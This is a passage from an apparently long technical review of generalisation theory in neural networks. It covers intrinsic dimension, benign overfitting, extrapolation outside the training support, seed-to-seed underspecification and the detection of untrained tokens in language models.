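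The proof covers the support with small cubes and builds a ReLU network that approximates the true function by a polynomial on each cube. The network uses no parameters for cubes that miss the support. With W parameters, the squared approximation error is of order W^(−2β/d), while the error due to noise grows like W/n. Balancing the two gives W = n^(d/(2β+d)) and a mean squared error of n^(−2β/(2β+d)), up to logarithmic factors. Nakada and Imaizumi also prove that no method has a better worst-case rate over all such functions and supports.

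For digit images with D = 784 and β = 2, the old rate requires about 2 × 10⁵⁹ times as many observations to halve the error. With d = 13, one of Nakada and Imaizumi's estimates for MNIST, the factor is about 19. Another of their estimation methods gives d = 37, which raises the factor to about 1,200. Which dataset appears simpler also depends on the method. The method that gives 37 for MNIST gives 9 for CIFAR-10, while the one that gives 13 for MNIST gives 26 for CIFAR-10.

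The theorem assumes Gaussian noise, a true function that is smooth on the whole cube [0, 1]^D, a network size suited to d and β, and training that finds the exact minimum of the squared error. It also gives only rates, which hold for sufficiently large n. The bound on the required network size contains a factor of D^d, which is over 10³⁷ for D = 784 and d = 13, so it can't be used to work out how many images to collect.

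Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, tested the idea on photographs. Their estimator uses the distances from each image to its k nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, a ball of twice the radius contains about 2^d times as many points, so the growth in the number of neighbours reveals d. They found:

| Dataset | Estimate for k = 3 | Estimate for k = 20 |
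|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 13 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 26 |
| ImageNet | 26 | 43 |

An ImageNet picture has 150,528 pixel values. The estimator assumes that the density is roughly constant near each image and that the images come from a smooth low-dimensional process. Nobody can check these assumptions for real photographs, so Pope and colleagues tried the estimator on images from a generative network in which only ten input numbers could vary. The estimates settled at around ten.

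They used the same generator to make pictures of two dog breeds with 16, 32, 64 or 128 free numbers. With more free numbers, a classifier needed more training images to reach a given test error. Changing the image size from 16 to 256 pixels a side, while keeping 128 free numbers, made little difference. This second test is fairly easy, because their resizing method only copies or drops pixels. The order of difficulty among real datasets mostly followed their estimated intrinsic dimension, with some exceptions when there were few training images. Intrinsic dimension can't be the whole explanation, since CIFAR-100 has a slightly lower estimate than CIFAR-10 but also lower reported accuracy (93.5% compared with 99.4%), presumably because it has ten times as many classes.

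The Minkowski dimension also depends on the exact support, so adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to every pixel raises it to the number of pixels, although a network's test error would hardly change.

### When spare directions help

In all these results, fewer directions make learning easier. The opposite holds for a linear model that fits noisy targets exactly. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, studied the smallest such fit, meaning the weight vector of least norm that reproduces every target. They define two effective ranks from the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the inputs' covariance matrix:

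rₖ = (Σ λᵢ)/λₖ₊₁ and Rₖ = (Σ λᵢ)²/(Σ λᵢ²), with sums over i > k.

If m eigenvalues remain after the first k and all are equal, both ranks are m. Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least bn, where b > 1 is a constant. If k* is small compared with n, noise of variance s² adds an error of about

s²(k*/n + n/R), with R evaluated at k*,

up to constant factors. The first term is the usual cost of estimating k* coefficients. The second is small if there are far more than n weak directions, because the fit can then spread the noise thinly over them.

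For example, suppose ten directions have variance 1, another 100,000 have variance 0.0001, and there are 1,000 observations. If b is at most 100, k* is 10 and R is 100,000, so the noise adds about 0.02s² to the error. With only 1,500 low-variance directions, the noise adds an amount comparable to s².

The weak directions work like a ridge penalty. They add about 10 to the inner product of each training input with itself but almost nothing to the inner product of two different inputs. In the ten strong directions, the exact fit is therefore nearly the same as ridge regression with α = 10/1,000 = 0.01.

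Sloppy data fail this test. If λᵢ = e^(−(i−1)c) with c = 0.1, every rₖ is about 10.5, so with more than ten observations no k* exists, and the error stays above a fixed fraction of s². Bartlett and colleagues show that adding a little noise of equal variance in every input direction, which thickens the support, can make the exact fit harmless, provided that the number of directions grows faster than n and the total added variance is small compared with n, but not exponentially small.

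The theorem doesn't cover supports with fewer than n dimensions, where a linear model generally can't fit n noisy targets. It also requires the best prediction to be linear in the inputs, and the coordinates along the eigenvectors to be independent with light tails. Inputs on a curve such as (x, x²) violate this independence.

Capacity bounds can also explain harmless exact fits. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) first bounds the norm of the smallest exact fit, then bounds the error of every exact fit with norm up to that bound. For the Euclidean norm, the bound on the expected squared error is roughly (s + |w*|√(T/n))², where w* is the true weight vector and T is the total variance of the weak directions. The second term has the same form as the Rademacher bound. In the example above, with s = |w*| = 1, the bound is about 1.21, and the error would be 1 even if w* were known exactly.

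### Bounds from learned features

The covariance matrix of the inputs is fixed, but a deep network's features change during training. Two 2026 papers measure complexity on the trained network's features.

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, give each trained network its own bound instead of one bound for the whole class. If layer l has dₗ units, it has dₗdₗ₋₁ weights. Their bound on the difference between test and training loss is roughly

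√( (1/n) Σ (dₗ + dₗ₋₁) rₗ ),

where rₗ is an effective dimension of the vectors that enter layer l. If these vectors occupy only r directions, the layer's weights matter only through r·dₗ numbers. Another r·dₗ₋₁ or so describe which directions they are, since the theory has to allow for every possible choice in advance. A layer with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and r = 12 then counts for about 98,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million.

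They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, varying the width of seven of the nine hidden layers, and residual networks on CIFAR-10, varying the depth. Dividing their measure by the standard number of training images (60,000 and 50,000) and taking the square root gives the size of the bound without its constants:

| Network | Parameters | Li and Xu's measure | Gap in error rate | √(measure/n) |
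|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, width 64 | 6.0 million | 64 million | 2.1% | 33 |
| MNIST, width 4,096 | 115 million | 48 million | 2.1% | 28 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 layers | 0.27 million | 8.8 million | 7.5% | 13 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 layers | 0.46 million | 10 million | 7.0% | 14 |
| CIFAR-10, 110 layers | 1.7 million | 2.6 million | 5.8% | 7 |

The measure falls as the MNIST networks get wider and as the CIFAR-10 networks get deeper than 32 layers, while their parameter counts rise. In the widest MNIST network, the features entering the last six layers had effective ranks between 12 and 22 out of 4,096. The measure is up to about 1,000 times smaller than a standard estimate of the VC dimension.

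But the loss lies between 0 and 1, so a bound of 7 or more guarantees nothing, unlike the PAC-Bayes bound of Yang and colleagues. The measure even exceeds the reported parameter count for every network in the table except the widest. It also does not track the gap on MNIST, which shows no clear trend with width. The evidence supports the claim that larger networks compress their features more, but gives weaker support to the claim that this compression explains their test error.

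Li and Xu's unconditional theorem uses the features' second moments over the whole input distribution, which nobody can compute from a sample. The version that uses only training data assumes that the sample's second moments are close enough to those of the whole distribution, and Li and Xu leave open when this holds for trained networks.

Kharel and colleagues get much closer to observed gaps, under narrower conditions. They ask how far the predictions move if we replace one training target with a fresh noisy one and refit. For Gaussian noise of variance s², the average squared movement is at most 4s²D/n, where D is the expected effective dimension at the trained weights, adjusted for the curvature of the loss. The expected difference between test and training loss is then at most

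√(8s²DL/n) + 2s²D/n,

where L is the expected training loss. D takes the place of the parameter count. On California Housing, a dataset of house prices, a network with 4,608 weights had an estimated effective dimension of 30.

Across six synthetic and real configurations, scores based on this formula were 1.6 to 2.9 times the observed gaps. On California Housing, the score was 0.137 and the gap 0.047. The scores aren't guarantees, because Kharel and colleagues set s² to 1 instead of estimating it and chose the scale of the effective dimension separately from the penalty used in training. They also compared the scores with errors on new inputs, which the theorem doesn't cover.

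The theorem also assumes that a formula involving the curvature of the loss describes how the predictions respond to small changes in the targets. An experiment with a small network tested this by gradually changing one target at a time. The formula held on 13 of 24 such paths, and on six of those 13 the fitted weights weren't a minimum of the loss.

### Inputs from another distribution

None of these results covers a change in the input distribution. Nakada and Imaizumi measure error only under the training input distribution, and the VC and Rademacher guarantees apply to new draws from that distribution. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, lists distribution shift among the problems that can't be solved with classical generalisation theory alone.

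A bound on expected loss does carry over to some changes in the input distribution within the support. If the new density is never more than C times the old one, the expected loss is at most C times what it was. For the earlier mixture, with one input in ten thousand from the wide interval, C is 10,000 when the new inputs are uniform on [−1, 1], so an expected squared error of 0.000001 on the mixture guarantees at most 0.01 on the new inputs. If all the training inputs come from [−0.1, 0.1], no finite C exists, so there is no such guarantee.

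Low capacity on a thin support can explain good test scores, but it doesn't make predictions outside that support more reliable. For the linear classifier with a million coordinates and data in a 20-dimensional subspace, the bound is good because 999,980 independent directions of the weights have no effect on outputs within the subspace. The data therefore don't constrain those directions, and predictions outside the subspace depend on them.

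## Which predictions outside the support are fixed, and what training does with the rest

A model's outputs on the support can fix some of its predictions outside the support, even when it has free parameters. For example, suppose the earlier linear model, which receives the same temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, is trained only on readings at 10°C and 20°C. One combination of its weights and bias is free, but changing it doesn't affect the output even at 100°C (212°F), far outside the support. Whatever the parameters are, the output at 100°C is nine times the output at 20°C minus eight times the output at 10°C.

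### The gradient criterion

The same reasoning works for any model that is linear in its parameters, f(x, w) = w·g(x), where the gradient g(x) doesn't depend on w. The data fix the prediction at an input x exactly when g(x) is a linear combination of gradients at inputs in the support:

- If g(x) = Σ aᵢg(xᵢ), then f(x, w) = Σ aᵢf(xᵢ, w) for every w. Two settings that agree on the support therefore agree at x.
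- If g(x) is not such a combination, subtract its projection onto the span of the support's gradients. This leaves a nonzero vector v orthogonal to all of them. Adding v to w changes no output on the support but changes the output at x by |v|².

For the quadratic, g(x) = (1, x, x²). The gradients on any interval span all three dimensions, so noiseless data from [−0.1, 0.1] fix the prediction even at x = 10. When the only inputs are −0.1 and 0.1, the two gradients leave one direction free, and every combination of them has a third entry equal to 0.01 times the first. The vector (1, x, x²) has that form only when x is −0.1 or 0.1, so the data fix no prediction outside the support. The temperature model also has one free direction, but its data fix the prediction for every consistent pair of readings.

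A fixed prediction can still be imprecise. If the estimated outputs at 10°C and 20°C have independent errors of variance one, the prediction at 100°C has variance 9² + 8² = 145.

### Sensitivity

A graded version of the criterion uses the Fisher matrix F and the same scale α as the effective dimension:

S(x) = g(x)ᵀ(F + αI)⁻¹g(x).

In the Bayesian reading, with noise variance s² and n observations, the data leave the prediction at x with a variance of s²/n times S(x). Averaged over the training inputs, S(x) equals the effective dimension. For the quadratic with α = 0.001, its values are:

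| Inputs | x = 0 | x = 0.1 | x = 1 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [−1, 1] | 2.2 | 2.2 | 8.9 | 111,000 |
| Uniform on [−0.1, 0.1] | 1.0 | 3.4 | 1,200 | 9.9 million |
| −0.1 or 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1,100 | 10 million |

With 1,000 observations on the narrow interval, and noise and prior variances of one, the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.06 at x = 0.1, 1.1 at x = 1 and 100 at x = 10. Without any data, the standard deviations would be 1.0, 1.7 and 101, so the data barely reduce the uncertainty at x = 10.

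More data means a smaller α. As α goes to zero, S(x) stays bounded exactly when g(x) meets the criterion. At x = 1, S(x) levels off at about 112,000 for the narrow interval, but for the two endpoints it grows without limit, roughly as 0.98/α.

A prediction that fails the criterion can still be reliable in practice. With inputs −0.1 and 0.1, the data don't fix the prediction at x = 0. But raising c₂ by 1 along the free direction changes that prediction by only 0.01, so it is accurate unless c₂ is very large. A prediction is reliable if the poorly determined directions barely affect it, which is why the cell-signalling model could predict new experiments even though its parameters were so uncertain.

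### Why the criterion is only local for neural networks

A neural network's gradient depends on its parameters, so the criterion covers only small changes around one parameter setting. For example, the earlier function relu(x + a) − a equals x on all inputs x ≥ 1 for every positive a. At a = 1, the prediction at x = −0.5 is −0.5, and small changes to a don't affect it, so the criterion classes it as fixed. But a = 0.1 fits the data equally well and gives −0.1 there.

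A global version has to compare every pair of functions the model can compute. Winckelman and Foucart (2026), in *A Different Perspective on Out-of-Sample Generalization*, do this with a constant η. Take the largest difference between two functions anywhere in the region of interest, and divide it by their largest difference at the data points. η is the highest value of this ratio over all pairs in the family. They prove that the worst error in the region is at most

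(1 + η)(approximation error) + η(training error + measurement error),

where the approximation error is the smallest worst-case error that any function in the family could achieve. For quadratics observed at −0.1, 0 and 0.1, η is 199 on [−1, 1], so errors of 0.001 at the three points can grow to about 0.2 at x = 1.

For standard ReLU networks, η is infinite. If an input lies outside the convex hull of the data, some hyperplane separates it from the data, and one ReLU unit can output zero on the data's side and a nonzero value at the input. Winckelman and Foucart show that keeping the kinks apart doesn't make η finite, and neither does limiting the size of the weights, unless the limit is very tight. In one dimension, they do find restrictions on a network's parameters that make η finite.

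An infinite η means badly behaved networks fit the data, but training need not find them. The network it finds depends on the starting weights, the training algorithm and any penalty.

### The component that gradient descent never changes

In linear regression with f(x) = w·x and the loss (1/2n) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)², one step of gradient descent with step size η (from here on a step size, not the constant above) is

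w ← w − (η/n) Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ.

Each training step changes w by a linear combination of the training inputs, so the component of w orthogonal to all of them keeps its initial value u₀ however long training lasts. Any new input can be written as p + z, with p in the span of the training inputs and z orthogonal to it. After training, the prediction is w·p + u₀·z, where the first term is determined by the data and the second by the random starting weights.

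The same holds for other losses, for random mini-batches and for momentum. It can fail for optimisers that rescale each coordinate separately, such as Adam, unless the missing directions line up with the coordinate axes, as they do when some pixels are always black.

For the quadratic, the gradients g(xᵢ) take the place of the inputs. Suppose the true function is x² and the only inputs are −0.1 and 0.1, so both targets are 0.01. If gradient descent starts with all coefficients at zero, the trained model predicts about 0.02 at x = 10. If c₂ starts at 1 instead, the model predicts 100, which is correct, and if c₂ starts at 5, it predicts about 500. The training loss is zero in all three cases.

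A weight penalty of ½λ|w|² adds λw to the gradient, which changes the rule for the orthogonal component to

u ← (1 − ηλ)u.

Weight decay shrinks u to (1 − ηλ)^T u₀ after T steps. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, u falls to 37% of its initial size after 10,000 steps and to 1% after about 46,000.

Directions that the data barely constrain behave almost like free ones. On the narrow interval, the quadratic's smallest eigenvalue is 0.0000089. With a step size of 1, gradient descent needs about 78,000 steps to halve the error in that direction, so a shorter run leaves most of the initial value in place.

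Very wide networks can behave like linear models in their parameters, because their gradients hardly change during training. In this limit, as Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, explain, a network trained to convergence with squared error predicts

f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹(Y − f₀(X)).

In the neural tangent kernel approximation, a trained network's predictions depend on inner products of the gradients of its output with respect to its parameters. If the gradient at an input x is a linear combination of the gradients at the training inputs, the untrained network's outputs cancel out of the prediction at x. Otherwise, part of the untrained network's output at x remains in the prediction, and that part varies with the random initialization.

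### ReLU networks trained on a subspace

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, work out how much the frozen weights matter. Their network has d inputs and m hidden ReLU units, and the data lie in a subspace of dimension d − ℓ. Training changes only the first-layer weights, which start as Gaussians with variance 1/d. The output weights are fixed at plus or minus 1/√m.

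At any input in the subspace, let k be the number of active units. The off-subspace part of the output's gradient with respect to the input is the sum of the k units' frozen weight vectors, each multiplied by its output weight. Each frozen vector has a squared length of about ℓ/d, and the vectors point in random directions, so the sum has a squared length of about kℓ/(md). Melamed and colleagues prove that its length is at least

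√(kℓ/(2md))

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). For 784-pixel images projected onto 32 dimensions, with half the units active, the bound is 0.49.

A second theorem concerns adversarial examples, inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier fail. It gives a single off-subspace direction that flips the predicted class of any input in the subspace, provided enough suitable units are active there. The input has to move a distance of at most a constant times the size of the output. But the theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)ln(m²d). With 784 pixels, that allows at most three hidden units. Melamed and colleagues attribute this condition to their method of proof.

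In both theorems, the problem comes from the starting weights, which suggests making them smaller or applying weight decay during training. If the weights start with standard deviation β, the off-subspace gradient is at most β√(2kℓ/m), a bound that shrinks in proportion to β. Weight decay multiplies the bound by (1 − ηλ)ᵀ, the same factor as in linear regression. In experiments with a three-layer network on digits projected onto 32 dimensions, smaller starting weights in the first layer increased the off-subspace distance to the decision boundary but had almost no effect on the distance within the subspace.

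Whether similar theorems hold for curved supports is an open problem. On a curve, the missing directions change from point to point, so an update from one training input can alter the weights in a direction orthogonal to the data elsewhere.

### Noise and depth

He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, find the same frozen first-layer weights in ReLU networks of any depth. To illustrate the effect, they took a digit classifier that is 98% accurate and changed its first-layer weights along the direction in which the images vary least. The output on a test image changed only when they also moved the image in that direction.

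Adding noise in the missing directions gives the support full dimension and makes the frozen weights trainable. For linear models with noise of standard deviation σ and N examples, the best fit has an off-subspace weight of at most about C/(σ√N), where C depends on the data and the target function. This weight comes from chance correlations between the noise and the targets, which shrink like 1/√N and are divided by σ when converted into weights. With σ = 0.01, the bound is C for 10,000 examples and C/10 for a million.

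Too little noise can be worse than none. If σ√N is small and the target isn't close to linear, the best fit can have larger off-subspace weights than the initial model. Gradient descent takes time proportional to 1/σ² to reach that fit, so stopping early can help.

ReLU networks needed much more data than linear ones to reduce the change in output off the subspace. In experiments with up to ten missing dimensions, the mean squared change fell roughly like 1/(σ²N^b), where N is the number of examples and b was between 0.33 and 0.46. For linear networks, b is 1. At b = 0.4, halving the mean squared change takes 5.7 times as many examples, compared with twice as many for a linear network.

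Adding noise also reduces accuracy. Anyone who doesn't know where the subspace lies has to add noise in every direction, which blurs the inputs within the subspace too.

In a deep network, training changes the otherwise frozen component even without noise. A deep linear network multiplies several weight matrices together, so changes that improve the fit also rescale the product's off-subspace part. He and colleagues analyse this for infinitesimal steps and matched starting matrices. With one data direction, the off-subspace weight shrinks if the weight along the data starts above its final value, and grows if it starts between zero and that value. Their equations imply that when the off-subspace weight is much smaller than the weight along the data, it grows in proportion to the (L − 1)/L power of the weight along the data, where L is the number of layers. In a five-layer network, doubling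 the weight along the data then raises the off-subspace weight by about 74%.

### Deep linear networks with weight decay

*Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Laus, Parkinson and colleagues, 2025) proves that weight decay removes the off-subspace component in deep linear networks. The task is to reconstruct a signal with d coordinates from m < d linear measurements, where all signals lie in an unknown s-dimensional subspace. The theorem assumes that the measurements roughly preserve the lengths of these signals, the weights start from a standard Gaussian distribution, and the hidden layers are wide enough.

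Training then has two phases. In the first, the reconstruction error falls by at least a fixed factor per step until it reaches a level proportional to the penalty λ. In the second, the error stays near that level while weight decay shrinks the off-subspace part of the network's overall linear map. After about 1/(ηλ) steps, multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the width, this part is smaller than a negative power of the width. A larger λ speeds up the second phase but leaves a larger reconstruction error.

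The benefit appears when test measurements contain noise of standard deviation σ. With weight decay, the noise adds an error of order σ√s, because only noise within the measured subspace gets through. Without it, the error is at least of order

σ(√(d(m − s)/m) − √s)

if the network fits the training data closely. For d = 200, m = 100 and s = 5, these are 2.2σ and 11.5σ, up to constants.

In the experiments, deeper networks ended with smaller off-subspace components. This doesn't contradict the result on depth from He and colleagues, which is for training without a weight penalty. Laus and colleagues also found that weight decay made a ReLU network more robust on data from three subspaces, but their theorem covers only linear networks and data that lie exactly in a subspace. It gives no useful guarantee for data that lie only close to one, as most real data do.

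### Far from the data

Frozen weights affect predictions even a small step off a thin support. Far from the support, predictions also depend on the activation function. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied ReLU networks along straight lines leading away from the origin. Every ReLU network has finitely many kinks along such a line, so it is eventually linear. They show that trained networks become linear soon after leaving the data. For two-layer networks in the wide limit, the slope comes within ε of its final value at a distance of order 1/ε. In experiments with various depths, widths and learning rates, a straight line explained over 99% of the variation in predictions outside the training range.

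ReLU networks therefore extrapolate most curved functions badly. If a ReLU network learned x² on [−1, 1] and continued with slope 2 from x = 1, it would predict 19 at x = 10 instead of 100. A two-layer network with the activation z² extrapolated quadratics well because it can compute only quadratics. A four-layer version, which can also compute higher-degree polynomials, did not.

ReLU networks extrapolate even linear functions less easily than linear models do. Xu and colleagues prove that a wide two-layer ReLU network learns a linear function everywhere, given enough data, if the support contains a connected set that meets every direction from the origin, such as a cube around the origin. Networks trained with one coordinate held constant, or with some coordinates always positive, extrapolated much worse. A linear model needs only inputs that span the space, so inputs with all coordinates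 positive can be enough.

Ziomek and colleagues show that layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size for each input, can limit predictions outside the support. For infinitely wide networks with ReLU or similar activations and no normalisation, some training set makes the prediction, averaged over random starting weights, grow without limit. A single normalised layer keeps this average bounded for every training set and input. In their one-dimensional experiments, ordinary networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while normalised ones soon levelled off. Levelling off prevents extreme outputs, but it gives wrong answers when the true function keeps rising.

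The guarantee depends on training as well as architecture. Ziomek and colleagues prove that some normalised networks have parameter settings that minimise the training loss but give arbitrarily large outputs on other inputs.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), Kang, Setlur and colleagues report a different pattern for images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, through noise, rotation or a change from photographs to sketches, predictions moved towards a constant. This constant was close to the best prediction one could make without seeing the input, such as the overall class frequencies. The pattern held across eight datasets, three loss functions, and convolutional networks and transformers.

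"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" looks to the hidden layers to explain why predictions often approach a constant on unfamiliar inputs. Weight matrices respond mainly to the few directions that training activations occupy. Unfamiliar inputs produce activations partly outside those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases dominate. The accumulated biases then give roughly the constant prediction that has the lowest average loss on the training data.

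This is compatible with the linear growth that Xu and colleagues found, because they moved inputs arbitrarily far from the origin, whereas corrupted photographs still have ordinary pixel values. It also fits the large off-subspace gradients that Melamed and colleagues found. With a gradient of length 0.49 spread over 752 missing dimensions, a step of length 10 changes the output by 4.9 in the worst direction, but typically by only 0.18 in a random direction. Adversarial inputs are among the exceptions that Kang and colleagues report.

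The loss function determines the constant, so designers can choose a loss that makes the constant a safe prediction. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible answer: 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a guess has an average reward of −3.5, so the best constant choice is to abstain. These networks abstained more often as the images became less like the training data. Ordinary classifiers almost never abstained, since abstaining was never the correct label in their training data.

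### Does a preference for simplicity help?

Small starting weights, weight decay and reversion to a constant all favour simple continuations. *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this preference for simplicity explains why networks often succeed on new kinds of input. In one experiment, an image generator was trained on pictures of circles that varied in background colour, circle colour and size, with two values for each. It saw only four of the eight combinations in training but generated the other four correctly.

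Ge and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce three-dimensional points near four corners of a cube. The networks also reproduced points near the other four corners. Networks trained to do something else at those other corners had larger weights.

The gradient criterion gives one reason for this success. A model with a bias and one weight per attribute has four parameters, and the four training corners fix all of them. For example, its output at (0, 1, 1) must be f(0, 1, 0) + f(0, 0, 1) − f(0, 0, 0). A model with extra terms for combinations of attributes has no such constraint, so its success has to come from a preference for small weights.

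Ge and colleagues also prove a guarantee for an estimator that penalises complexity. They assume that, by some chosen measure, the true parameters are the simplest of all those that minimise the expected loss on the training distribution. If every alternative is more complex by at least a fixed amount, the estimator's excess loss on the new inputs is of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee depends on the assumption about simplicity, which the training data can't test. Suppose in another world the rule is the same for the four training combinations but changes when two attributes occur together. Both worlds produce the same training data, so the same procedure learns the same model in both, and that model can be right about the new combinations in at most one of them.

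Simplicity also depends on how we measure it. Suppose the temperature model has learned to output the temperature in Celsius, but one sensor is now faulty and the model receives 20°C and 100°F (37.8°C). Among the settings that fit the training data, the one with the smallest squared weights, ignoring the bias, predicts 33.6°C. If we first rescale both inputs to have the same variance, the setting with the smallest squared weights predicts 28.9°C. Both predictions are wrong whichever sensor is faulty, because the true temperature is 20°C if it is the Fahrenheit sensor and 37.8°C if it is the Celsius sensor.

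Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe when a preference for simplicity helps and when it hurts. In their theory, a learner given N examples picks the model p with the lowest total

L(p) + N·D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label due to its imperfect predictions. Suppose that a shortcut, such as recognising water birds by the water behind them, costs 100 bits and wastes 0.3 bits per label. Recognising the bird itself costs 1,000 bits and wastes 0.05. A third model costs 10,000 bits and wastes nothing, because it also works out where each photograph was taken and uses local patterns. With these invented numbers, the learner uses the shortcut up to 3,600 examples, the bird up to 180,000, and the local patterns after that.

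More data therefore helps at first by ruling out the shortcut, but it can later hurt predictions at new locations. Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, with colour as the shortcut and small watermarks as the complicated local cue. As the training set grew, the features the networks relied on changed as the theory predicted.

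## Trained networks that agree on test data and differ elsewhere

If the training data leave some predictions undetermined, repeated runs of the same training procedure should agree on ordinary test data and disagree on some other inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Researchers usually find such models by retraining with a new random seed, which changes the starting weights, the order of the training examples, or both.

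### Language models trained from different seeds

Language models that differ only in their seed score almost the same on standard benchmarks. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three models with three billion parameters each had average benchmark scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports largely stable performance across fifty pretraining runs of smaller models.

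Individual predictions agree less well. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities of models with different seeds. The models converged faster and more reliably on frequent tokens and function words than on rare tokens and content words. After an early phase of divergence, larger models slowly became more alike again, but small ones did not.

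Much larger differences can appear on a new task. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in their seeds. The training text consisted of statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, and identified each city by a code, never by its coordinates. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network to find the signed angle between two line segments, each joining two cities. In each fine-tuning question, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The final test mixed the two groups.

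The pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band. After fine-tuning, the median network answered 89% of new same-group questions correctly to within 10°. On mixed questions, the networks' best accuracies during fine-tuning ranged from 7% to 50%, and 216 of the 278 networks never got clearly above 20%, the level that Yang and Park treat as no generalisation. Choosing networks by their pretraining loss hardly helped. Of the 27 with the lowest loss, two reached 30% on mixed questions, about as many as would be expected among 27 chosen at random.

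The pretraining seed mattered more than the fine-tuning seed. Yang and Park picked 43 of the networks at random and fine-tuned each ten times. The standard deviation was 3.6 percentage points between pretraining seeds and 2.1 points between fine-tunings of the same network.

They traced the difference to how the networks represent the cities. They took two networks that generalised poorly and trained them further on ordinary pretraining text, while also training the activations in the fifth of their six layers to be closer to those of a network that generalised well. They kept matching the activations during fine-tuning, and accuracy on mixed questions rose from below 10% to 28% and 27%. Training the poor networks to match the good network's next-token probabilities instead made their outputs on pretraining text more alike, but accuracy on mixed questions stayed at about 7%.

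Real language models of modest size also vary with the random seed used in training. The public Pythia family includes models trained from ten seeds at each of two sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters. Yang and Park fine-tuned these models on facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked questions that required combining two facts in a way the fine-tuning had not covered for those people. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across the smaller models and from 30% to 54% across the larger ones. They leave open whether much larger models vary as much.

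### Earlier experiments

Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network can also agree on test data and differ elsewhere. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on ordinary examples was between 83.6% and 84.8% in every run. On pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

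*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding by Juneja and colleagues that, among these 100 networks, those that used sentence structure and those that relied on shared words lie in separate basins of the training loss. Counting the free directions around one kind of solution therefore gives no information about the other kind.

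D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in many kinds of model. For photographs, they trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, all from the same pretrained weights. The table gives the mean accuracy and the standard deviation between copies:

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
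| The same, heavily pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| The same, with altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| ObjectNet (familiar objects in varied settings) | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

Models with similar accuracy can still disagree on many individual inputs. On average, two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers for 16% of the ImageNet photographs and 51% of the ObjectNet ones.

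A simple example is a standard epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average time D that a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days and when β = 0.7 per day and D = 2 days. But the model predicts that 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 4.5% in the second.

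### Tokens that never appear in training

Rare tokens give a more direct view of parameters that the data never constrained. A language model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is usually built separately, from its own data. Its vocabulary can therefore include tokens that rarely or never appear in the model's training data. A well-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which is in the vocabulary that GPT-J inherited from GPT-2.

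Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, use a model's weights to find tokens that were absent from its training data. If the model has separate input and output embeddings, training changes a token's input embedding only when the token appears in the input, apart from any weight decay. The input embeddings of unseen tokens either keep their starting values, which are usually small, or shrink towards zero, so an unusually short embedding suggests that the token was absent from training.

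If the model uses one table for both input and output embeddings, every training step changes all the embeddings. The embeddings of unseen tokens drift in a shared direction because these tokens are never the right prediction. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of tokens known to be unused, then look for other embeddings that point in nearly the same direction.

They check the most suspicious 2% of tokens with prompts that ask the model to repeat them, and count a token as confirmed if the model gives it a probability below 1% on every prompt. For OLMo v1.7, a model with public training data, the embedding measures closely tracked how often each token occurred in training. Some of their counts are:

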